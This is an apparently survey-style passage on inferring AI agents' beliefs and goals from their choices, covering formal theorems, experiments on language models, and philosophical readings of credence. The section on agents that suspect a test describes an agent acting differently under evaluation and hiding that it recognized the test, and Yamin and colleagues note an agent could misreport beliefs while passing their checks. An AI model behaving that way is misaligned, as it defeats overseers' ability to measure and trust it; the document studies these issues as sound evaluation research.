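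Richens and colleagues point out that the same algorithm works if the agent is competent according to its own world model, meaning that its choices give it nearly the best chance of success it believes it could have. The algorithm then returns the agent's own model, with the same error bound, so the engineer would find a credence of about 0.1. This brings back a form of charity, because the engineer has to assume that the agent acts sensibly on its beliefs. The assumption is weaker than the softmax assumption, since the agent's mistakes can follow any pattern as long as they don't lower its chance of success too much by its own estimate.

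The agent must also adopt the goal it receives. Suppose the coding agent dislikes failures and values success through file B only half as much as success through file A. With a credence of 0.3 and 20 runs, it will switch at 5 instead of 6, and the engineer will infer a credence of about 0.25. With 1,000 runs the engineer will infer 0.29, because the agent's dislike of failures affects its choice only when the two predictions are about equally likely. Repetition could not have improved the inference from the wife's insurance decision, because her husband's recovery was a single event. Even with many runs, an agent that refuses to have anything to do with failures will always open file A, so the engineer will learn nothing about its credence.

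### Less competent agents and hidden states

Several papers from 2026 relax the assumptions that the agent sees everything and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. If δ were one half, the agent could choose between the two files by tossing a coin every time, and an interpreter would learn nothing from its choices.

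Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The engineer could make the agent choose between "the next run fails" and "the next s runs all succeed". If the agent's credence that a run will fail is 0.3, it prefers the successes when s is 3 (probability 0.34) and the failure when s is 4 (the probability of four successes is 0.24). This switch implies a credence between about 0.28 and 0.32, an estimate at least as precise as the one from the test with 20 runs. Comparing several failures in a row with several successes narrows the range further. But the short test is more sensitive to the agent's preferences. The agent that values predictions of failure half as much as predictions of success would appear to have a credence of about 0.23.

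Cifuentes's theorem also covers agents that cannot see the state of the environment, but this result is weaker than it sounds because the goals refer to the true states. An agent can therefore achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent may not need to know how the environment works to achieve them. In the extreme case where every state looks the same to the agent, its choices need not reveal anything about the environment.

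*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses bets to study hidden states, and requires only that the agent does well on average. As with the cages, a bet with the same prize either way shows only which outcome the agent thinks more likely, so the interpreter offers a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. An agent with credence 0.3 in the event prefers betting on it to entering any of the three lotteries with lower chances, which gives an estimate of 3/10.

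This resembles the tickets at different prices, but Nayebi adds a guarantee for agents that make mistakes. With K lotteries, the average squared difference between the estimate and the correct probability, given what the agent has seen, is at most

2 × average regret + 1/(4K²)

Regret is the proportion of its best possible chance of winning that the agent gives up. With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. An average regret of 1% raises this limit to 0.15, and adding more lotteries would reduce it only slightly. The interpreter can therefore remain unsure of the agent's credence even when the agent gives up very little of its chance of winning.

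When part of the environment's state is hidden, an agent also has to remember what it has seen. Nayebi proves that if an agent's memory doesn't distinguish two histories that call for opposite bets, the agent must lose some of those bets. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) examines a related case in which nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so any knowledge of the environment has to be in its memory.

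The interpreter may have access to the agent's Q-values as well as its choices. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows et al., 2026) uses these Q-values, which are the agent's estimates of the total reward each action will bring, to infer its world model. Each Q-value should equal the next reward plus the discounted value of the state the action leads to. If the interpreter knows the rewards, it can search for the world model that makes the Q-values satisfy this equation.

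Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move a simulated arm to just four positions, then recovered a world model accurate enough to plan almost perfectly for goals the agents had never practised, such as reaching a certain speed. Agents that performed better also had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In another task, driving a car up a hill, one agent learned from goals about position and another from goals about speed. Their recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. The two agents may have held the same false beliefs, or the shared errors may have come from how the researchers trained the agents and extracted the models. The method doesn't cover environments with hidden states.

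### Watching a medical AI

Bellot and colleagues ask what an interpreter can learn by watching an AI, without setting its goals or changing its environment. They assume that the AI acts as if it had an internal causal model, in which a rule sets each variable's value from other variables and unobserved factors. An intervention replaces one of these rules, for example by fixing a patient's blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues define a belief as a probabilistic statement derived from the model, such as a probability of 0.8 that a treatment will work.

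The main assumption is that the AI is grounded in its environment, meaning that its internal model gives the correct probabilities for the effects of every decision it could take there. Like rational expectations in economics, grounding rules out false beliefs about familiar situations. It remains uncertain what the AI believes would happen in new circumstances.

An AI is weakly predictable in new circumstances if the interpreter can rule out at least one decision, whichever of the possible internal models the AI has. It is strongly predictable if the interpreter can rule out all but one.

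The main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B to maximize the number of patients who do well. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can observe a patient's type. Two of the types naturally have a certain blood pressure, called the target level. The AI must now treat patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at the target level. The table shows which types do well in ordinary practice, and which would do well on the second drug under two internal models the AI might have.

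| Type | Naturally at target level | Ordinary practice: A | Ordinary practice: B | Model 1, level fixed: A | Model 1, level fixed: B | Model 2, level fixed: A | Model 2, level fixed: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
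| 5 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share who do well | | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

In ordinary practice the two models make identical predictions, and an AI with either would prescribe B, so nobody could tell from its behaviour there which model it has. Once the second drug fixes blood pressure, an AI with model 1 would still prescribe B, but an AI with model 2 would switch to A.

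The record does limit how strongly the AI could prefer either treatment. The second drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients. All of them do well on B and half do well on A. The other 60% never have the target level naturally, so the AI could believe anything about how they would respond. It could therefore expect between 40% and 100% of patients to do well on B, and between 20% and 80% on A.

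Bellot and colleagues define an AI's preference gap as the difference between the two treatments' expected utilities according to the AI's own model. The gap in favour of B is at least 0.40 − 0.80 = −0.4, and the gap in favour of A is at least 0.20 − 1.00 = −0.8. Without any observations, both minimums would be −1. The observations have ruled out some internal models, but the interpreter still can't rule out either treatment, because that would require the minimum gap in favour of the other to be above 0.

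The AI would be more predictable if the new circumstances were more like the old ones. Suppose that 90% of patients naturally had the target level, and that 80% of all patients on B both had this level and did well, compared with 20% of those on A. The AI would expect B to work for 80% to 90% of patients on the second drug, and A for 20% to 30%, so the interpreter could rule out A. Watching an AI that is grounded in several environments can also narrow the range. But if the AI learns only that the rule for some variable has changed, without learning how, the interpreter can never rule out any decision.

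### Weaker assumptions, fairness and harm

Several relaxed versions of the result allow for an AI that is less accurate, less rational or less well understood. The table shows how some of them affect the medical example.

| What the interpreter assumes | Minimum gap in favour of B | Minimum gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded and wants patients to do well | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The AI's probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
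| The AI wants something that is present in at least 90% of cases where patients do well | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The AI may want something unrelated to whether patients do well | −1 | −1 |

Bellot and colleagues estimated the second row by random sampling, so the true minimums may be slightly lower. The last row shows how much the method depends on knowing the AI's utility. If the AI doesn't reliably choose the better of two similar options, the interpreter can rule out a treatment only when the guaranteed gap exceeds a positive threshold. Knowing the causal structure helps the interpreter. For example, the range narrows if the interpreter knows that a recorded variable fully explains any correlation between blood pressure and recovery that isn't due to one affecting the other.

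Behaviour reveals even less about whether an AI considers its own decisions fair. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair to someone if it would have had the same expected utility had they belonged to another group, such as another gender. Suppose the average utility for people in one group is 0.7. The AI could believe that they would have averaged anything from 0 to 1 in the other group, so the gap could be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. Whatever the average, this range includes 0 and has a width of 1. An interpreter can therefore never conclude from behaviour that the AI believes its decisions are unfair, or that it believes they are close to fair.

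An AI's beliefs about harm are partly identifiable from its behaviour. Under the paper's definition, a treatment harms a patient if they would have done better with a default treatment. Suppose A is the default. In ordinary practice, B can't harm patients who naturally have the target level, because all of them do well on B. Among the other 60% of patients, a third do well on A and a third do well on B. The AI might believe that these are the same people, so B harms nobody, or that they are different people, so B harms 20% of all patients. Its behaviour is compatible with both beliefs and with anything in between.

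### Setting goals, intervening and watching

The two papers from 2025 differ in what the interpreter is assumed to know and be able to do. Bellot and colleagues assume that the AI's credences about familiar situations are correct, and ask what it believes about unfamiliar ones. In the version of their method that recovers an agent's own world model, Richens and colleagues do not assume this, but measure the agent's credences about a familiar environment by giving it many goals there.

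Setting goals wouldn't distinguish the two models in the medical example, though. An engineer could give the AI goals that involve any combination of blood pressure and recovery, and learn how probable it thinks each combination is under each treatment. Models 1 and 2 give the same probabilities for all of these combinations. Their predictions differ when something other than the treatment sets the patient's blood pressure. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can be competent at many goals without knowing which of two simultaneous variables affects the other.

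An interpreter who can intervene in an agent's environment can learn more about its beliefs than one who only observes. Richens and Everitt proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that an agent must have learned a causal model if it keeps performing well when the workings of its environment change in many different ways. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains the proof with an example in which an agent chooses between two treatments. The experimenter varies the probability that an intervention sets a hidden variable to one value rather than the other, and finds the probability at which the agent switches treatments. Because the experimenter knows the agent's utility, each switch gives an equation that the agent's beliefs must satisfy.

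The same procedure distinguishes the medical AI's two possible models. Suppose the engineer sets blood pressure at the target level for a fraction α of patients and at the other level for the rest, then asks the AI to choose one treatment for everyone. Under model 1, at the other level, 60% of patients would do well on A and 40% on B, so the AI should switch from A to B when α rises above 0.25. Under model 2, each treatment would work for 40% of patients at the other level, so the AI should choose A whenever α is above 0. A single test with α at 0.5 would distinguish the models, because the AI should choose B under model 1 and A under model 2.

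| Source | What the interpreter does | What it takes as known | What it can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellot and colleagues | Watches | The agent's utility, and that its credences about familiar situations are correct | A range for its preferences in new situations |
| Richens and colleagues | Sets many goals | The goals, and that the agent is competent at them | The probabilities of each action's results |
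| *Robust agents learn causal world models* | Changes the environment and tells the agent how | The agent's utility, and that it stays competent after each change | A causal model of whatever affects its utility |

None of these methods recovers an agent's goals and its world model together, so the limits on joint inference still apply. The proof about interventions also assumes that the interpreter knows exactly how likely the agent is to take each action. Nobody has yet worked out how many experiments the interpreter would need if each one showed only a single choice, which Levine lists as an open problem.

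An engineer with a test server can set a coding agent's goals and intervene on the server. Suppose database changes tend to fail when the server is busy, and the engineer wants to know whether the agent believes that the load causes the failures. The agent's bets about failures on the existing server would show only that it expects failures and heavy load to occur together. The engineer would have to reduce the load, tell the agent about the intervention, and repeat the bets. If the agent then considers failure as unlikely as it does when the server happens to be quiet, it probably believes that the load causes the failures.

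Some beliefs would remain hidden even then. Nayebi proves that the probabilities of each action's results don't, in general, determine what would have happened in the same case under a different action. An engineer could therefore learn exactly how likely the medical AI thinks each treatment is to work and still not know how many patients it believes it is harming.

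## Tests on language models and AI agents

Researchers have also used the cage experiments, in which a subject sees some balls and says which of two cages they came from, to test whether an interpreter can infer a language model's credences from its choices. Mu and colleagues gave versions of ChatGPT the tasks that economists had earlier given to students and fitted the same statistical model to both sets of answers.

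### Credences inferred from choices

In the main experiment, two thirds of the balls in cage A and half of those in cage B are marked. The experimenter chooses a cage by rolling a ten-sided die, so the subject knows the probability of cage A (0.6, for example). The subject then learns the results of six draws with replacement and says which cage the balls came from.

Mu and colleagues assume that subjects combine these two pieces of information roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but may give them the wrong weights:

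log-odds of A = c + v × log(P(balls | A) / P(balls | B)) + w × prior log-odds of A

For a perfect Bayesian, c is 0 and both v and w are 1. A positive c means a bias towards cage A. If v is larger than w, the subject relies too much on the balls and too little on the die. The subject then chooses using a softmax, with the reward for a correct choice set to 1. The method therefore fixes the desire and the form of the planner, and infers the credences and the amount of noise.

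Estimates for 79 students at the University of Wisconsin put about 44% of them in a group with a v of 2.48 and a w of 1.39. If the chance of cage A is 0.4 and four of the six balls have the mark, the correct credence in A is 0.48. These weights give 0.57, so students in this group would tend to pick A, the less likely cage.

Mu and colleagues ran GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the same problems at various temperatures and treated each temperature as a different subject. The temperature sets how randomly a language model picks each word. In a second experiment, subjects stated a probability instead of choosing a cage. The payment rules made an honest answer the best one for anyone who wanted the payment.

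| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a cage: chance of being right, as a share of the best possible | 84.9% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| Choosing a cage: choices that agree with Bayes' rule | 59.4% | 77.7% | 85.5% | 81.9% |
| Stating a probability: chance of being right when choosing accordingly, as a share of the best possible | 75.0% | 93.0% | 99.4% | 96.0% |
| Stating a probability: variation in the answers that the correct credence explains | 0.7% | 41.8% | 88.0% | 63.5% |

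Tossing a coin would score about 71% on the first row. GPT-3.5 got less than halfway from there to a perfect score, and GPT-4o did slightly better than the students. These models are now several generations old. In a brief test, a later model, o1, chose almost perfectly.

The evidence about the method is less dated. For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the best-fitting credences stayed close to 0.5 regardless of the evidence from the balls. Taken at face value, this means that GPT-4o was hardly ever confident. But a statistical test could not reject the alternative that its credences were correct and its choices were noisier. When GPT-4o had to state probabilities, its median answers almost matched Bayes' rule. An engineer who had only the choices and trusted the best fit could have reported a credence near 0.5 when the model would have answered 0.9.

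The same thing happened when Mu and colleagues used two statistical techniques to sort 221 Californian students into types. Both techniques gave similar predictions of the students' choices, but one classified almost half the students as having nearly flat credences, while the other classified about half as giving the balls too much weight.

The method did better at detecting noise. It sorted GPT-3.5's answers into two types without using the temperatures, and the average temperature of the noisier type was nearly twice that of the other.

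The language models also wrote out their reasoning, so Mu and colleagues had another language model check 500 answers from each version for the source of the errors. GPT-3.5 ignored the die in 82% of its answers. GPT-4 almost never did, but it miscalculated the final probability in 72% of its answers, compared with 22% for GPT-4o. In 3% to 5% of each version's answers, the choice of cage contradicted the reasoning before it. In one of these, GPT-4o gave the probability of cage A as 2,612,736/4,200,459, which is 0.62, and then chose B. A person who checked 50 of GPT-4o's answers found this contradiction in 7 of the 17 that left the probability as a fraction, and in at most 1 of the 33 that used a decimal.

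How often GPT-4o made this mistake depended on how it wrote the number, which has little to do with confidence. An interpreter that infers confidence from the error rate, as the softmax model does, will therefore misjudge it. Models that hardly ever make mistakes are also difficult to interpret, because confidence can't be inferred from perfect choices.

### Stated probabilities and decisions

An interpreter can learn more by asking many different questions about the same case. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each of several models 16 questions about hundreds of cases in three fields. The models judged whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. Three questions asked for a probability in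 some form, and 13 asked for a decision. The strongest model was GPT-5.6 Terra, which is much newer than the models in the cage experiments.

Smolin and Wilder assume that all 16 of a model's answers depend on a single credence, and that the model becomes steadily more likely to act as this credence rises past some threshold. They fix the form of this rule and infer the credence and the threshold. They then check whether a credence inferred from some of the answers predicts the rest.

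Smolin and Wilder found that, for the most capable models, the inferred credence correctly predicted which of two cases would get the higher answer about 80% to 95% of the time. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. For the strongest models, the answer to one plain request for a probability provided over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Using two hidden numbers for each case instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

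The thresholds help separate belief from desire. Suppose a model has credence 0.4 that a player is the werewolf, but turns down a bet that wins 2 points if the player is the werewolf and loses 1 point if not. An agent that wants as many points as possible should accept this bet if its credence is above 1/3, so an interpreter who sees only the refusal will infer a credence below 1/3. An interpreter who also sees the other 15 answers can conclude that the credence is 0.4 and that the model is reluctant to bet.

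Smolin and Wilder described the same decisions in three ways: as bets, as a trade-off between two kinds of error, and as an instruction to act above a stated probability. Weaker models often acted only at a higher credence when the decision was described as a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds for acting were nearly the same for all three descriptions and close to those the instructions implied.

Smolin and Wilder set the scale of the inferred credences by assuming that a model's stated probabilities equal its credences on average. Otherwise, an interpreter could double the log-odds of every credence and halve each decision's sensitivity to those log-odds, and the predicted decisions would not change.

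GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds give some support to that assumption. Suppose the model stated probabilities with log-odds half as large as those it acted on. If it were told to act above 5%, its threshold would then appear to be 19%. The inferred thresholds closely matched the instructed ones, which suggests that the model's stated probabilities were not distorted in this way. But this inference about its beliefs assumes that it wanted to follow the instructions.

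Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, instead fix the model's credence at the probability it states and leave its utilities open. They then ask whether any roughly rational agent with that credence could have made the same decisions. Their definition of "roughly rational" includes softmax agents and many others.

Such an agent's decisions should give no information about the truth beyond what its stated probability gives. Suppose a model puts the probability of heart disease at 0.3 for each of 200 patients, and diagnoses the disease in half of them. If 40% of the patients it diagnosed turn out to be ill, and only 20% of the others, its decisions contain information that its stated probability leaves out. As the stated probability rises, the agent's decisions should also shift towards options that are better if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues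 prove that an interpreter can test only these two conditions unless they assume more about the agent's utilities.

One study tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four kinds of diagnosis. In all 16 combinations of model and diagnosis, the decisions contained information that the stated probabilities did not. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama, but only 5% or 6% for the others. The decisions clearly shifted the wrong way in just one combination, when Llama diagnosed children with fever.

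The extra information doesn't necessarily mean that a model is concealing what it believes. A model that rounded its answers to the nearest tenth would produce the same result. So would one that reached a different credence each time it reasoned about a patient, because Yamin and colleagues ask for the probability and the decision in separate sessions. They acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could meet both conditions while misreporting its beliefs.

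### Inferring what a language model wants

Researchers have also used inverse reinforcement learning to infer rewards from language models' behaviour. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) does this for each token (a word or part of a word), treating the token as an action and the text so far as the state. The paper shows that ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The trained model's log-probability for a token is then a reward for that token plus a shaping term, as in the example of the student and the two doors.

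This analysis cannot represent false beliefs about what an action does, because adding a token to a text always has the same effect on the text. It could describe which words a coding agent tends to write when it changes a database, but not the agent's mistaken belief about what the change will do. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests that inverse reinforcement learning could help interpret the rewards that training from human feedback produces, and that psychologists' models of how people infer goals could provide a benchmark.

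In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the method to a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, that had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a fully visible simulated grid. They used the network's internal activity to estimate its beliefs about its position, the key and the door. They inferred the value it placed on each state from its moves, assuming it chose moves by a softmax with β fixed at 1.

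They then split the shortfall in each decision into two parts. Suppose the agent has credence 0.6 that it is in a place where going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 0, and credence 0.4 that it is in a place where the reverse is true. It goes right, which has an expected value of 0.4. Going left would have had an expected value of 0.6, so 0.2 of the shortfall comes from failing to act on its beliefs and desires. An agent that knew where it was would always get 1, so the other 0.4 comes from uncertainty.

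Over 3,194 decisions, the average shortfall from failing to act on beliefs and desires fell from 0.47 when the model had to act immediately to 0.27 when it could reason first, while the shortfall from uncertainty rose from 0.21 to 0.31. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the model's actions more consistent with its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

The inferred values are a weak point in this conclusion. In held-out states, they predicted the model's move only 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four moves. The model may therefore appear not to act on its desires partly because those desires were inferred incorrectly.

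Three cases are easier to interpret. In each, the model tried to walk into a wall, but when Okcu and colleagues asked it separately about the same position, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Someone who saw only the move might have inferred that the model didn't know about the wall.

### How strongly an agent pursues a given goal

Measures of goal-directedness hold the desire fixed and test how well the agent serves it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) starts with a known utility function and finds the most random behaviour that achieves each level of expected utility the agent could reach. The agent's score depends on how well the best of these behaviours predicts its actions, which is close to fitting β for an agent with known desires. Some of the levels are lower than random behaviour would achieve, so an agent that reliably works against the goal can score as high as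 one that reliably pursues it.

A low score on a task can also reflect a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, allow for this with the following measure:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

In one test, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. Suppose two random blocks make a 15 cm tower on average, and a model could average 19 cm by measuring as carefully as it can. If its towers actually average 17 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.5.

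Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing it separately on parts of the task. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when building something than when its only task was to find a block's height. Most didn't make full use of their abilities. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

The tower task also illustrates how belief and desire can be confused. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then carried on without doing so. An interpreter who saw only the single measurements might infer that the model was confident about the heights, but its text suggests that it had doubts and didn't think resolving them was worth the effort. Everitt and colleagues point out that their measure doesn't cover goals such as giving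 short answers or finishing quickly, which developers may have trained models to pursue. An interpreter who leaves out such a goal will overestimate how confident the model is.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also changes the environment and gives the agent several goals at once, to test whether the agent still acts in line with the supposed goal.

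The main studies differ in what they assume and what they infer:

| Study | Credences | Desires | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues | Inferred from choices | Fixed: being right is worth 1 | Softmax, with the noise inferred |
| Smolin and Wilder | Inferred, on the scale of the stated probabilities | Thresholds for acting inferred | Form fixed, sensitivity inferred |
| Yamin and colleagues | Fixed at the stated probability | Left open | Any roughly rational one |
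| Okcu and colleagues | Estimated from internal activity | Inferred from moves | Softmax, with β fixed at 1 |
| *Measuring Goal-Directedness* | Not inferred | Fixed | Close to a softmax, with the randomness fitted |
| Everitt and colleagues | Not inferred | Fixed by the prompt | Measured against the model's abilities |

None of these studies infers credences and desires together from actions alone, as BToM does for the student at the food trucks. The two that infer something about both also use the model's stated probabilities or its internal activity.

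### What is easier than with people

Asking a person how likely something is can change what they do next. Yamin and colleagues avoid this problem with a language model by asking it for a probability in one session and a decision in another, where it has no memory of the first.

Repeated runs also provide far more data. Two of the agents in the earlier cage example had very different credences, but the rates at which they picked cage A differed by only 1.6 percentage points. About 4,000 choices from each would usually be enough to distinguish them, which is feasible with a language model but not with a student. However, GPT-4o's choice contradicted its own reasoning in almost 5% of its answers. If the interpreter has the wrong model of such mistakes, repeating the experiment will only make it more confident in a wrong estimate of the agent's credence.

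Some of the apparent randomness in people's choices comes from information the observer doesn't have. Rawat and Rust explain that economists often assume a decision maker chooses the best option, but that the choice looks random because the researcher cannot see everything that went into it. An engineer can record every word a language model receives and control the temperature, which leaves fewer unknowns.

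Okcu and colleagues interrupted gpt-oss-20b at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. In half the decisions, its preferred move had stopped changing by about the midpoint of the reasoning.

These interruptions also showed that the model rarely changed its preferred move because it had corrected a mistake about its surroundings. Okcu and colleagues asked it six questions about its current situation before and after each of 682 changes in its preferred move. An answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 cases. An inverse-planning program might explain these changes of move as changes in belief, since that is the main way it can account for a change of plan. But the six questions did not cover everything that might matter,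 such as the model's predictions about what would happen several moves later.

### Stakes and wording

Tickets and lotteries can reveal an agent's confidence only if the agent cares about the prize. An experimenter can write any stakes into a prompt but cannot pay a language model. Economists usually assume that people prefer more money to less, but Yamin and colleagues consider it hard to justify a similar assumption about a language model, or to make the model believe in a reward that exists only in a simulation.

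A prompt can also change how much a model seems to care. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when Everitt and colleagues told it to "really go for it", and worse ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter. An interpreter who assumed that the model's desire was the same in both cases would have to attribute the difference to a change in belief.

When Mu and colleagues reworded the cage experiments, replacing the cages and balls with ponds and fish, none of the three GPT versions did significantly better or worse. But they used only 100 trials for each version, so they could have missed a moderate effect. When Yamin and colleagues told each model how they would score its probability, the answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little, but Llama's changed a lot.

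Wording can matter much more in the middle of a decision. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to gpt-oss-20b's reasoning stating that its second-choice move was correct. The model always switched to that move when it had given less than 0.7 probability to the move it would otherwise have made. Even when that probability was at least 0.95, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move less than 10% of the time. The model may have treated the added sentence as evidence and changed its beliefs, or it may just have continued the text in the most natural way, and its move would be the same in both cases.

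### Actions made of text

The student in the food-truck scene had only a few possible moves, but a language model can express the same answer in many ways. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) gives the example of "Heads" and "The coin landed on Heads", which describe the same event. If a model gives these two answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and a tails answer 0.5, an interpreter who looks only at "Heads" will report a credence of 0.3 instead of 0.5. Even adding up the probabilities of every phrase that means heads might not reveal the model's credence, because, as the paper points out, a response also depends on what the agent intends to do. A model trying to name the more likely side of a biased coin may answer "Heads" every time, even if its credence in heads is only 0.6.

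The interpreter must also decide whether it is measuring the credence of a model or of a single run. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Separate runs of one model can therefore have different credences, even when they start with the same information.

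Repeated runs can mislead an interpreter if the agent's beliefs differ between runs. Suppose that in half its runs a coding agent reasons its way to a credence of 0.9 that a database change will fail, and in the other half to a credence of 0.1. If the engineer offers it tickets that pay 1 unit if the change fails, it will buy them in half the runs whether the price is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. An interpreter who assumes a single credence will conclude that the agent is unsure and chooses almost at random, although in every run it was fairly confident and chose well. The engineer could avoid this error by repeating the offers after the same reasoning.

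### Agents that suspect a test

Many methods for measuring credences put an agent in an artificial situation, and a capable agent may realize this. It may then act differently, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

Suppose the coding agent has credence 0.3 that a change will destroy a database, and losing the database would reduce its utility by 100 units. The engineer raises the penalty for making a copy until the agent stops making one. If the agent takes the situation at face value, it will stop when the penalty reaches 30 units, and the engineer will correctly infer a credence of 0.3. But if it also has credence 0.5 that the database is a fake that nobody needs, it will stop at 15 units, and the engineer will infer a credence of 0.15. If the agent instead thinks it is in a test that rewards caution, it may keep making copies at a much higher penalty, and the engineer will infer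 too high a credence.

The engineer could correct for this by also inferring the agent's credence that it is in a test. Asking the agent directly might make it more suspicious. Comparing its behaviour in the test with its behaviour on real work would be more informative, if the two situations differ in nothing else that the agent cares about. An agent that wanted to hide how it behaves on real work would also have a reason to hide that it had recognized the test.

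## What an inferred credence is

Suppose an inverse-planning program analyzes a coding agent's actions and reports that the agent has a credence of 0.7 that the next database change will fail. The report could be wrong because the program had too little evidence or the wrong forward model. To check it, an engineer needs some idea of what would make it correct, and philosophers disagree about that.

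### Three readings of the number

On a realist reading, the inferred credence is a state of the agent's network that combines with whatever works as the agent's goals to cause its actions. This state rises when the agent reads that a test has failed and falls when it reads that a test has passed. The report that the agent has a credence of 0.7 is true if the state represents a probability of 0.7.

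A dispositional reading identifies the credence with a pattern in what the agent would do, whatever inside the agent produces that pattern. An agent with credence 0.7 that the change will fail would pay up to 0.7 units for a ticket that pays 1 unit if it does. It would also copy the database first, unless copying was more than 70% as bad for it as losing the data. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes a definition of this kind from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. On his view, an agent believes something if it tends to do what would get it what it wants if this belief and its other beliefs were true.

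Interpretationists, including Davidson and Dennett, hold that the agent has credence 0.7 if the best interpretation of its behaviour as a whole includes that credence. This is close to the dispositional reading, but the two can give different answers when the agent's behaviour is inconsistent. Suppose the agent buys tickets as if its credence were 0.7, makes copies as if it were 0.6, and asks for human help as if it were 0.8. A dispositionalist may conclude that the agent has no definite credence, because its dispositions don't form a single pattern. An interpretationist can still hold that its credence is 0.7, if attributing that credence makes the best sense of all three kinds of decision. A realist would ask whether the agent has one internal state that it uses inconsistently, or three separate ones.

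Bayesian theory of mind (BToM) doesn't settle whether an inferred credence is a real state inside the agent. Its equation looks realist because it treats a belief as an effect of what the agent sees and a cause of what it does. But the calculation uses only the probability of each action given what the agent has seen, so any system with the same probabilities will receive the same credence.

The readings differ most when two pairs of credences and utilities fit equally well. Suppose copying the database lowers an agent's utility by 2 units, and losing the data would lower it by 10. An agent with credence 0.7 that the change will fail expects to lose 7 units if it doesn't copy, so it usually copies. A second agent has credence 0.1 that the change will fail, but gains and losses matter seven times as much to it if the change fails and a third as much if the change succeeds. It also expects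 to lose 2 units by copying and 7 by not copying.

For a realist, at most one of these pairs is correct. The engineer can't tell which by watching, and the report of 0.7 might be false even if no action ever contradicts it. On a purely behavioural version of the dispositional reading, the two pairs describe the same dispositions, so no further fact makes one correct rather than the other. An interpretationist might prefer the first pair because its utilities are simpler. That preference would be part of what makes 0.7 correct, whereas for a realist it is only a guess about something hidden. If nothing favoured either pair, an interpretationist would have to accept that the agent's credence was indeterminate. Davidson accepted this kind of indeterminacy, but Lewis doubted it would arise.

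This affects how an engineer should read the program's probabilities. Suppose the program gives the first pair a probability of 0.99 and the double 0.01, entirely because of the program's prior. A realist can take the 0.99 as a degree of confidence about the agent's internal state. On the behavioural reading, it isn't a probability of anything, and a better report would list both pairs as equivalent descriptions.

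### The interpretationist argument for AI belief

Interpretationism offers a short route to the conclusion that some AI systems have beliefs:

1. A system has beliefs and desires if they make rational sense of its behaviour.
2. Beliefs and desires make rational sense of the behaviour of some AI agents.
3. Those agents therefore have beliefs and desires.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini need only this weak form of the first premise. They leave open whether having a belief consists in being interpretable.

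Their evidence for the second premise comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. A language model controlled each resident, and a file stored the resident's observations and plans as sentences. One resident's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The resident invited others around town, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that without the goal of a party, little would connect these conversations or explain why the party gradually took shape.

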